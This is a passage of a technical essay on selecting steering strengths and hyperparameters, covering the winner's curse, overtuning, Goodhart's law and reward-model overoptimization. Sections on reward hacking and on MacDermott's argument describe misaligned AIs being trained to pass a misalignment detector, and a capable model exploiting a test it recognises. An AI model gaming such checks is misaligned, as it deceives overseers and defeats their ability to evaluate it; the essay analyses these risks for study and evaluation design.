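With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score is within ε of its true value, so the strength with the highest measured score has a true score within 2ε of the best. For 14 strengths, δ = 0.05 and scores from 0 to 1, ε is 0.80 with five prompts, 0.25 with 50, 0.13 with 200 and 0.06 with 1,000. The guarantee with five prompts is nearly useless. For scores from 0 to 2, each ε doubles.

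The number of strengths has little effect on ε because it appears inside a logarithm. With 200 prompts, going from 14 candidates to 110 raises ε only from 0.13 to 0.14.

This guarantee assumes that the engineer listed the candidates before seeing any scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that using earlier scores to design later candidates can, in the worst case, make the error grow like √(K/n) instead of √(ln K/n). For 50 candidates and 200 examples, those quantities are 0.50 and 0.14. Adding a few strengths around the current best is a mild case of this, less serious than rebuilding the steering vector every time the validation score disappoints.

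Real searches rarely do as badly as either formula allows, because the candidates tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that any two were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Accounting for this similarity quadrupled the number of models that researchers could safely test on the same images.

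### One grid or a joint search

Similarity between candidates is also the main reason a search over strength alone overfits less than a joint search over layer, vector and strength. Strengths 2.0 and 2.1 of the same vector give almost the same answers, so trying the second hardly raises the chance of getting a high validation score by luck. Different layers or vectors can give quite different answers, and a joint search also has many more combinations to try.

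Suppose the errors in the validation scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.8 across 14 strengths and 0.4 across 110 combinations of layer and strength. If all the candidates in each search were equally good, the winner's score would be too high by an average of 0.76e in the first search and 1.97e in the second, where e is the standard error of one candidate's score. The joint search may still be worthwhile because layers can differ a lot in how well they work, but it needs more validation data.

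Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, searched jointly over layers and strengths for five behaviours on three models. They tried five strengths at each of 22 layers, making 110 runs per behaviour and model, and scored them on 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts. To skip most of the layers, they then computed how far apart the training examples with and without the behaviour lie along each layer's steering vector, relative to the spread within each group. They steered only at the three layers with the greatest separation, which took 15 runs.

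On multiple-choice questions, the shorter search achieved a median of 97% of the full search's improvement on test data, but it sometimes did much worse. For hallucination on Gemma, it reached a test accuracy of 76%, compared with 96% for the full search. On open-ended answers, the median was 100% when the vector was built from activations averaged over the whole response and 90% when it was built from only the last token's activations. Some of the last-token cases fell far short of the full search.

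Hundia and colleagues ranked layers on training data to save computation, which also leaves fewer candidates to compare on the validation set. If 110 independent candidates all had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would score about 18 points too high on a 50-question test. The best of 15 would score about 12 points too high. Testing every candidate on the same questions reduces both figures, but small differences are still too noisy to interpret. On Llama's sycophancy test, accuracy was 86% without steering and 82% at the setting chosen by the short search, a difference of two questions.

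Another way to shrink a joint search is to choose the layer first. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers vision-language models toward acknowledging ambiguous questions, compares layers using only strengths of +1 and −1. It averages the results over all models and datasets to reduce noise, then tunes the strength with the layers fixed. However, the best layer at strength 1 may not be the best at strength 4. In LocUS, Tallini and colleagues swept only the strength. They set the size of each steering subspace from the data used to build it, without looking at any steering results, and chose the strength for toxicity on 308 validation prompts. By contrast, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* tunes two strengths together on its 30 examples.

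### How much harm researchers have measured

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give each of the two harms its own formal definition. The incumbent is the setting with the best validation score so far in the search.

- Meta-overfitting is the incumbent's true error minus its validation error. It measures the inflated report.
- Overtuning is the current incumbent's true error minus the lowest true error of any incumbent so far. It measures how much the search lost by replacing a better setting with one that only looked better.

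They also express overtuning as a share of the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the starting setting, so a value of 1 means the search lost all of that improvement. Suppose the starting error is 30%, an early incumbent reaches 20%, and the search ends on one with 22%. Overtuning is 2 points, and relative overtuning is 0.2 because the largest improvement was 10 points.

Schneider and colleagues computed this for seven public collections of tuning experiments, mostly on ordinary prediction tasks. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had a value above 1, meaning that tuning left the model worse than it was at the starting setting. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

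These percentages exclude the roughly 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test score by at least 0.001 over the starting setting, because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless values. This exclusion is important for steering because when a vector barely works, there may be no better strength to find, and the chosen strength can then only match the unsteered model or do worse.

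In one collection, the researchers could compare conditions directly, using 14,400 runs of 500 random settings each. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by about 47%. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off. When overtuning occurred, it was about half as large for log loss, which uses the model's probabilities, as for accuracy, which only counts correct answers. An engineer who can score probabilities or grades should therefore hesitate before reducing them to pass or fail.

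Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of ignoring the usual advice and selecting models on the test set. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. For each architecture they drew 30 new splits of the data, and on each split they trained models with 30 random settings. They then chose one of those 30 models by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. Both rules chose from the same trained models, so any gap came only from the data used for selection.

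| Benchmark | Task | Inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recognising images | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA | Judging grammar | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MNIST-1D | Recognising digit-like signals | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| MRPC | Detecting paraphrases | 0.99 to 1.58 |
| RTE | Judging whether one text implies another | 1.26 to 2.81 |

The ranges cover the average inflation for the eight architectures. Average inflation was largest on RTE, which has the least data of the three language tasks, and smallest on CIFAR-10, which has by far the most data. In 35 of the 40 cases, it was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same architecture.

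Rankings barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every architecture on the test set. Two neighbouring architectures swapped places on MRPC and two on CoLA, and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Test tuning raised all scores by similar amounts. When they tuned only one architecture on the test set, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. It would be similarly unfair to compare a steering method's best validation score over 14 strengths with the score of a written prompt that had no strength to tune.

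The experiment used random search, in which earlier results don't influence later candidates, and the researchers warn that adaptive searches could overfit more.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found that choosing among candidate models on the test set raised the scores of their own automatic model selection software only slightly on average. The software had appeared to beat two established systems while choosing this way. They reran it and compared the test score of the candidate that did best on the test set with that of the candidate a validation set would have chosen. Over 79 classification datasets, the first was higher by an average of 0.27 percentage points, compared with an upper bound of 1.30 from the formula σ√(2 ln K)/√n.

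The bound was loose partly because it assumed about 40 candidates per dataset, while the median in the rerun was 16, and used the shortcut in place of κ. Correcting both would lower it to roughly 0.85. The candidates also shared test rows, so much of the luck in their scores cancelled out. Finally, the bound measures inflation above the average candidate, but Zhang and Zhao compared the winner with a candidate already well chosen using validation data. Their paper was released with several figures marked as pending, so the exact numbers may change.

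The average also hides a skewed pattern. On two thirds of the datasets, the gap was zero, and on one it was 3.25 points.

Errors were much larger in systems that improve themselves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions, which stayed the same for up to 20 rounds. The final score on those questions was higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

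The most worrying runs started from instructions that were already good. In four such runs on each of two tasks, using 16 questions, validation scores rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The instructions left little room for improvement, so the validation gains were mostly due to chance.

### Why most averages are mild

Hu and Tang give a formula that explains much of the difference between these results. The basic derivation assumed equally good candidates. If their true scores instead vary with standard deviation s, and e now stands for the noise specific to each candidate, the winner's score is too high by an average of

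κ(K) × e²/√(s² + e²)

When s is zero, this is the original formula. When candidates really differ, more of the winner's lead comes from quality rather than luck. In the example with five shared prompts, e is 0.12. If the true scores of the 14 strengths have a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected overstatement is about 0.08. If all 14 had the same true score, it would be 0.20 on shared prompts and 0.46 on separate ones. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which real strengths may not have, so it is better for estimating the rough size of the overstatement than for correcting a reported score.

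The low averages for overtuning come mainly from searches with hundreds or thousands of validation examples and real differences between the candidates. Steering experiments often lack both. Tuning a separate strength for each of 500 concepts on five prompts means making 500 noisy choices, and for some concepts no strength has much effect. I would therefore not apply the 0.27 points, or the 60% of runs without overtuning, to a steering sweep of that size. The runs with 16 questions are closer in amount of data, but they reused those questions for 20 rounds, which makes overtuning worse than in a single sweep.

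A larger validation set doesn't always lead to a better choice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, increasing the set from 16 to 256 questions raised a small model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points on a question-classification task. It made no clear difference on school mathematics problems, because there was hardly any gain to find. In both cases, the larger set made the reported gains more accurate.

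### Spending the data well

If the engineer can't run many prompts at every strength, dropping the bad strengths early saves replies. Schneider and colleagues recommend revisiting this approach, known as racing. Scoring 14 strengths on 100 prompts each takes 1,400 replies. Scoring all of them on 20 prompts, dropping the worst ten and giving the other four 80 more takes 600. A good strength could be dropped after an unlucky start, so the first cut should remove only strengths that are clearly behind. Taimeskhanov and colleagues advise searching only below the strength at which the model breaks down, which also avoids spending replies on bad strengths. This does little to reduce the winner's curse, because a strength that produces gibberish was unlikely to win anyway.

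Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data when the same examples must be used both to build the intervention and to tune its strength. In five-fold cross-validation, the engineer divides the examples into five parts, builds the intervention from four of them, scores every strength on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring, so that every example counts toward the choice. In Schneider and colleagues' comparison, running five-fold cross-validation five times cut the odds of overtuning by about 38% relative to a single validation split.

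The compute needed for cross-validation depends on the method. A steering vector takes little time to rebuild, but testing 14 values of beta in DPO with five folds means 70 training runs. If the intervention comes from separate data and doesn't change, cross-validation is unnecessary, and the engineer can score every strength on all the validation prompts.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* varied the number of examples used to build each steering vector and found that vectors from small datasets work best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets keep improving at higher strengths. A strength tuned on vectors built from four fifths of the data may therefore be too low for a final vector rebuilt from all of it.

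Some researchers draw a new validation split for each candidate, which gives up the advantage of comparing candidates on the same examples. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) reports that this often leads to a better final model, especially when each candidate gets only one split, probably because a fixed split can keep favouring the same kind of setting. When Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that reshuffling slightly increased overtuning overall. But it lowered the odds of overtuning by about 23% for single splits scored by ROC AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. These experiments retrained a model for each setting, so a new split changed the training data as well. A steering sweep uses the same vector throughout, so I think the case for shared prompts is stronger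 there.

Holding back a separate set for the final choice can also make the final model worse, because it leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study of 118 datasets that found this effect. A test set used only for reporting can be fairly small. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each run on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But that error was still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

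### Leaning toward the weaker strength

When several strengths score about the same, the one-standard-error rule is a principled way to choose a weak one. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) states the usual form of the rule, which is to choose the simplest, or most regularized, model whose estimated error is within one standard error of the lowest. For an intervention, the natural counterpart is the weakest strength whose score is within one standard error of the best, which in DPO means the largest such beta.

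In the flattery example, the lowest count was 15, at strength 4, with a standard error of about 3. The count at strength 3 was 17, which is within one standard error of the lowest. The count at strength 2 was 22, which is outside that range, so the rule selects strength 3.

Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced the rule in 1984 for regression trees, which can change shape completely after a small change in the data. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) reports that the rule made the trees more stable while keeping their predictions nearly as accurate. For interventions, a weaker setting also gives some protection against side effects, many of which the validation score leaves out and which often grow with strength. A stronger setting is safer when too little intervention is the greater danger, as with a vector meant to stop a model from giving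 out instructions for weapons.

The one-standard-error rule can be too conservative. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), it selected models half the size of those with the lowest error. With five prompts and a standard error of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2, it could select a strength that has almost no effect. Using one standard error is also only a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* notes that a conventional 5% significance test would correspond to about 1.6 standard errors.

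Part of the excess comes from using the wrong standard error. Candidates scored on the same examples share much of their noise, so the right one is the standard error of the difference between two scores. At a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.63e instead of e. *Resonance Statistics -Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) shows the effect in nuclear physics, where the task is to decide how many resonances, or sharp peaks, a set of measurements contains. The original rule gave far too few, while a modified version that accounts for the shared data came close to the true number.

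*Cross-validation* (2021) explains that even the ordinary standard error has no unbiased estimate from a single run of cross-validation, because the folds reuse one another's data. An engineer who scores a fixed intervention once on each prompt can avoid this problem by computing the difference in score between two strengths on every prompt and taking the standard error of those differences.

*Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) adapts the rule for cases where it is unclear which candidate is simplest. The adapted rule chooses the candidate with the lowest estimated loss plus one standard error. In a steering sweep, this would mean choosing the strength with the highest score minus one standard error, which penalizes strengths whose answers are sometimes excellent and sometimes broken. That makes the rule attractive near the strength where answers start to break down, but it does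 not generally favor weaker strengths.

### Smoothing the curve

A single lucky score is less likely to mislead an engineer who also checks the scores at neighboring strengths. If the true score changes gradually with strength, an isolated spike is probably noise. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found a roughly single-peaked pattern, in which the number of answers successfully revised rose and then fell as steering grew stronger.

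The simplest method replaces each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This cuts the standard error by about 42% if the noise is independent. The reduction is smaller when the strengths are tested on the same prompts, because the errors in neighbouring scores then tend to go in the same direction. An engineer can also fit a curve through all the points and take its peak. Schneider and colleagues discuss a version of this for Bayesian optimization, a search method that fits a model to the scores measured so far. The search can then return the setting with the highest predicted score, even if another setting had a higher measured score.

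Smoothing can shift the choice away from the best strength when the curve is lopsided. In the table of invented frankness results, the harmonic means for strengths 1 to 5 were 60.7, 74.8, 73.9, 71.3 and 40.0. Strength 2 has the highest score, but after averaging with neighbours it scores 69.8 and strength 3 scores 73.3, so strength 3 is chosen instead. This can happen even without noise in the data, because the score climbs steeply before strength 2 and then stays nearly flat through strength 4. An engineer who smooths should use a finer grid around the peak, so that neighbouring strengths have nearly the same true score.

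## When a better score means a worse result

Larger validation sets, shared prompts and smoothing all help an engineer find the strength that truly scores highest, but they don't help if a different strength serves the goal better.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording of Goodhart's law to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

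In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus noise, so selecting the highest score also selects for favourable noise. Sampling error is one source of this noise and produces the winner's curse. Other noise remains no matter how many prompts the engineer uses. For example, a language-model judge may give high grades to a phrase that appears often at strength 3 but rarely at 2 or 4. Regressional Goodhart alone doesn't make the highest score a bad choice. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed across strengths, with variances of 4 and 1, a strength that scores one point higher still has a true value 0.8 points higher on average.

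Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. In a sweep, an engineer might check a judge's frankness grades against human ratings of the model's ordinary answers, among which the blunter ones are usually franker. At strength 5, the answers may be rude without being frank and still get high grades.

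In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. SmolLM3's multiple-choice results fit this description, because steering changed them by making the model favour one answer letter. Comparing the steering vector with random vectors catches some such effects, but not those specific to the steering vector.

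The fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, requires another agent that exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. A fixed steering vector is not an agent, but the problem could arise when developers train a capable model against a test it can recognise.

### Few tries, long distances

Trying ten strengths is a very weak search. Best-of-n sampling gives a useful comparison: a system draws n answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a standard formula for how far this moves the outputs from the original model:

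KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 10, the divergence is only 1.4. Each of the ten candidates is an ordinary answer from the original model, so the selected answer can't be very unusual.

A strength sweep can include candidates much further from the original model than best-of-n sampling would typically produce. If steering at strength 8 changes the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.1 per token (a word or piece of a word), the total over a 200-token answer is 20. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.3 billion draws to reach the same divergence.

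A higher strength can therefore make the score misleading because it changes the model more, just as trying more strengths can. Each increase moves the answers further from those on which people have seen the score agree with the goal. A sweep of only two strengths, 0 and 10, has almost no winner's curse, but it can still pick a disastrous strength.

Distance is only a rough guide to the danger. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes move the outputs a long way without affecting either the score or the goal, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a model trained by reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007 and the training score improved from −0.35 to −0.09, but accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Training logs often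 average KL over tokens, so the distance for a whole answer may be larger. By the end of training, accuracy on 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, while the answers had become longer and included more citations.

### A worked model

Let the true value of using strength s be

g(s) = 10s − s²

The benefit grows in proportion to the strength s, and the damage grows with its square. The best strength for the goal is s = 5, which has a value of 25, compared with 0 for leaving the model alone.

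Now let the score include an unwanted reward of 4 points per unit of strength, perhaps because stronger steering makes answers longer and the judge favours long answers. The score is then

m(s) = g(s) + 4s = 14s − s²

Its slope, 14 − 2s, is zero at s = 7, so the engineer chooses 7.

| Strength | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 33 |
| 5 | 25 | 45 |
| 6 | 24 | 48 |
| 7 | 21 | 49 |
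| 8 | 16 | 48 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 |

Between strengths 5 and 7, the score rises by 4 and the true value falls by 4.

More validation data only makes the choice of 7 more certain. If each measured score has an independent standard error of 2, strength 5 scores higher than strength 7 by chance about 8% of the time. With four times as many prompts, the standard error is 1 and this happens about 0.2% of the time.

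The extra data still helps somewhat, because noise can also lead the engineer to choose 8 or 9. If the chosen strength averages 7 and has variance v, its true value averages 21 − v, so the expected loss compared with the best strength is 4 + v. More data shrinks v, which comes from sampling error, but not the 4, which comes from the gap between the score and the goal.

For the general case, let the true value be as − bs² and the unwanted reward cs, with a and b positive. The score peaks at

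s = (a + c)/(2b)

and the true value there is

(a + c)(a − c)/(4b) = (a² − c²)/(4b)

The best possible value is a²/(4b), so the loss is c²/(4b), or (c/a)² as a share of the best possible value. In the example, an unwanted reward of 1s would reduce the benefit by 1%, while 4s reduces it by 16%.

When the unwanted reward reaches 10s, the engineer chooses strength 10, which does no good. Any larger reward leads the engineer to choose a strength that does harm. At 12s, the engineer chooses 11, where the true value is −11 but the score is 121, far higher than the 49 in the original example.

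Only an error that changes with strength affects the choice. A judge that adds the same 20 points at every strength would leave the peak where it was. The error can also favour lower strengths. If a judge marks down good but unusual phrasing, c might be −4, and the engineer would choose strength 3 and again lose 4 points of value.

Real curves aren't exact parabolas, and the unwanted reward may not grow linearly. But a smooth curve usually looks much like a parabola near its peak, so the formula is a fair guide to how much a small gap worsens the result. It is much less reliable for large gaps.

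### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Having people judge answers at many optimization strengths takes a great deal of labour, so Gao and colleagues took a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

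The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the gold score R with these formulas:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the steering coefficient and the DPO setting. α sets how quickly the gold score rises, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink.

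The best-of-n formula is the parabola from the worked model with d in place of s. It peaks at d = α/(2β), where its value is α²/(4β). With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 draws. At 22,000 draws, d is 3 and the gain is a quarter below its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted, which is better evidence than a good fit to old data. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the same formula also describes DPO and related methods well.

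If the proxy's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Because it fell instead, the researchers attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the answers move outside the range the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and training on more comparisons also led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

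Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the model stop earlier on the same curve, which limited the damage from a flawed score but didn't improve the score itself. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. They also note that the gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

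### How far the preference data can take a model

A proxy trained on more comparisons should support a larger move from the original model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much larger, under these assumptions:

- Each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
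- Each answer is relevant to a new prompt with probability p.
- Annotators compare M pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which answers future prompts will make relevant.
- The original model chooses among relevant answers without regard to their rewards, and the tuned model may move from it by an average KL divergence of at most K.

They proved that the average gain in true reward is then at most

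σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If the reward is normally distributed, a model that stays within the distance budget K can't raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). The data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even a perfect ranking only allows the model to choose the best of those, which on average is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

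With pM = 1,000, the limits meet at K = 7.6, where the gain is at most 3.9σ. Ten times as much data raises K only to 9.9 and the maximum gain only to 4.5σ. Aouad and colleagues construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound, and conclude that the budget should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

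They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so these data barely distinguish it from the √(log M) curve that the theory predicts. Tests on the two larger proxies with clean labels did favour √(log M).

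The theorem shows that more distance brings no further gain once the data limit binds, but it doesn't show that more distance makes the result worse. The reason to expect harm comes from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues. Developers also can't simply plug their own numbers into the formula, because nobody knows p and similar answers in real data have similar rewards.

M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, so grading more validation prompts with the same scorer in a strength sweep doesn't change M. Training the scorer on ten times as many comparisons would improve it, although slowly.

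### Rare but very large errors

The harm from selecting only the highest-scoring answers also depends on how often the score is wildly wrong. For example, answers might have true values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a judge might score them almost exactly, except for one in 1,000 that it overrates by 50 points. The top 10% of answers by score would have an average true value of about 9.5. The top 0.1% would all be overrated answers, with an average true value of 5, the same as answers chosen at random.

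El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed selection by a score that equals the goal plus an independent error. When goal and error are both normally distributed, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, although the score slowly gets worse at ranking the best candidates. When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the improvement levels off. When the error follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the goal first improves and then falls back to the average it would have without selection. They call it weak Goodhart when further selection is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful.

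For heavy-tailed errors like these, they suggest keeping at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about half. Picking one in ten would require a correlation of about 0.995. The strengths in a sweep aren't independent random candidates, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but it is a reason not to rely on a high correlation alone.

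Their simulation of a recommender system is closer to a strength sweep because it also tunes a single number, which sets how far the system adjusts its suggestions after each user response. The score understated the effect of past recommendations on the user's tastes. Across 100,000 random settings, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. A setting of 0.19 had the highest score, 61,099, but achieved only 986 on the goal, while a setting of 0.31 achieved 56,539 on the goal.

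*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL limit doesn't always protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the original model gives an answer overrated by t points once in every t² answers, and training raises that to once in every t, the average score rises by about 1 point. This requires a KL divergence of only about 0.006 for t = 1,000, and about 0.00001 for t = 1,000,000. The score can therefore rise without limit while the model barely changes and the true value doesn't improve. If the original frequency were e^−t instead, the same one-point gain at t = 1,000 would require a divergence of about 1.

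Kwa and colleagues proved a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal. If the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can raise it indefinitely. The rewards they examined from two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, but they doubt that real errors are independent of the goal.

Heavy-tailed errors in the score are probably more dangerous in training than in a steering sweep. Most sweeps use grades with a fixed range, such as 0 to 100, so the errors can't be unlimited. A sweep also chooses from a few strengths, whereas training can push a model toward rare answers that the score overrates. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the worst outcomes when errors have the heaviest tails where the true goal is least met. Strong steering may come close to this case, because it can garble text, and judges are likely to be least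 reliable on garbled text.

### When to stop short of the maximum

The score is almost flat near its peak, but the true value may be falling quickly there as strength increases. In the worked model, reducing the strength from 7 to 6 lowers the score by 1 point but raises the true value by 3. Sampling error is one reason to choose a weaker strength when scores are nearly tied, and this is another.

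Choosing a strength below the score's peak helps only if the score rewards strength too much. In an example where the score wrongly subtracts 4s at strength s, the score peaks at s = 3, and going back to s = 2 lowers the true value from 21 to 16. If the score's errors are independent, light-tailed noise, choosing a lower strength only gives up some of the benefit.

The engineer needs at least a few measurements of the goal to know where to stop. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that under best-of-n sampling and some similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. A single turning point is fairly easy to find, because ratings at a few settings show which side of it the engineer is on. Their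 algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it using a sample of true rewards. The proof covers methods that favour high-scoring answers from the original model in a regular way. Steering works differently, so its curve could change direction more than once.

Another option is to select less aggressively. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 possible actions at a time and scored them in a simulator with deliberate errors. Across 60 task cases and three kinds of error, choosing the highest-scoring of 75 actions raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an error-free simulator, the same method raised it to 49.8%.

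More selection therefore helped overall, but not everywhere. In a group of tasks that the researchers highlighted because they showed the problem, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75. With 50 runs per setting, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so this case alone is weak evidence. Under the same kind of simulator error, choosing actions at random, with higher odds for higher scores, raised safe completion across all tasks to 52.2%, from 47.8% when always taking the top-scoring action.

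Khattar and colleagues also tried allowing only actions that the simulator predicted to be safe. Under one kind of error, the number of unsafe decisions rose from 95 to 161 as the number of candidates went from 5 to 75. A larger pool contained more unsafe actions that looked safe and scored well. A coherence floor has the same weakness if its judge misses the damage from strong steering.

Correcting the score can remove the need to stop early. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a pessimistic correction to the score when choosing among answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy under ordinary best-of-N sampling rises and then falls as N grows, but with the correction it keeps rising.

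Developers can also retrain the scorer as the model moves. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the distance d into k rounds, with a fresh reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that overoptimization shrank from round to round and that gains levelled off after three rounds. In a steering sweep, developers could similarly collect human ratings of answers at the chosen strength, correct the judge and sweep again.

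### Whether selection can game a validation set

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes a good case that a test is harder to game when it is used only to check the result of training. In his example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change can make a misaligned AI pass. If developers train against the test, they probably teach misaligned AIs to pass it, and the chance that a passing AI is aligned stays near 10%. If they instead discard every AI that fails and try another idea at random, the chance is 50%, because out of 100 attempts, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned AIs pass.

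The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the candidates are random and that the test is equally accurate on all of them. A strength sweep can break the second assumption. If the test passed 50% of bad models at high strengths instead of 10%, because their faults took unfamiliar forms, 9 good models and 45 bad ones would pass, so only 17% of the passing models would be good. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation searches use earlier scores to choose later candidates and usually aim for the highest score, although he expects this to cause much less overfitting than training does.

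In the worked model, nobody trained on the score, yet the engineer still chose a strength of 7. Drawing fresh validation prompts wouldn't have helped, just as splitting the data doesn't remove the systematic model errors that Bastani and colleagues studied. Validation was still useful, because a strength picked at random between 0 and 10 would have had an average true value of only 16.7. The objection holds fully only until someone uses the score to select.

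*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that keeping a measure out of training isn't always better. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate. In MacDermott's example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the final odds are even. If training on the measure raised the initial odds to 1 to 1 but reduced the ratio to 2, the final odds would improve to 2 to 1.

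Adding a neglected measure to the selection rule may lead to a better choice of strength, but that measure is then no longer an independent check. An engineer with several measures of the goal can put most of them into the rule and keep one back to check the result after choosing the strength. If the engineer then changes the strength because of that measure, it is no longer independent either.

### How a gap shows

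When two measures of the same goal peak at clearly different strengths, at least one of them has a score-goal gap. In the worked model, human ratings that followed the true value would peak at a strength of 5, while the judge's score peaks at 7.

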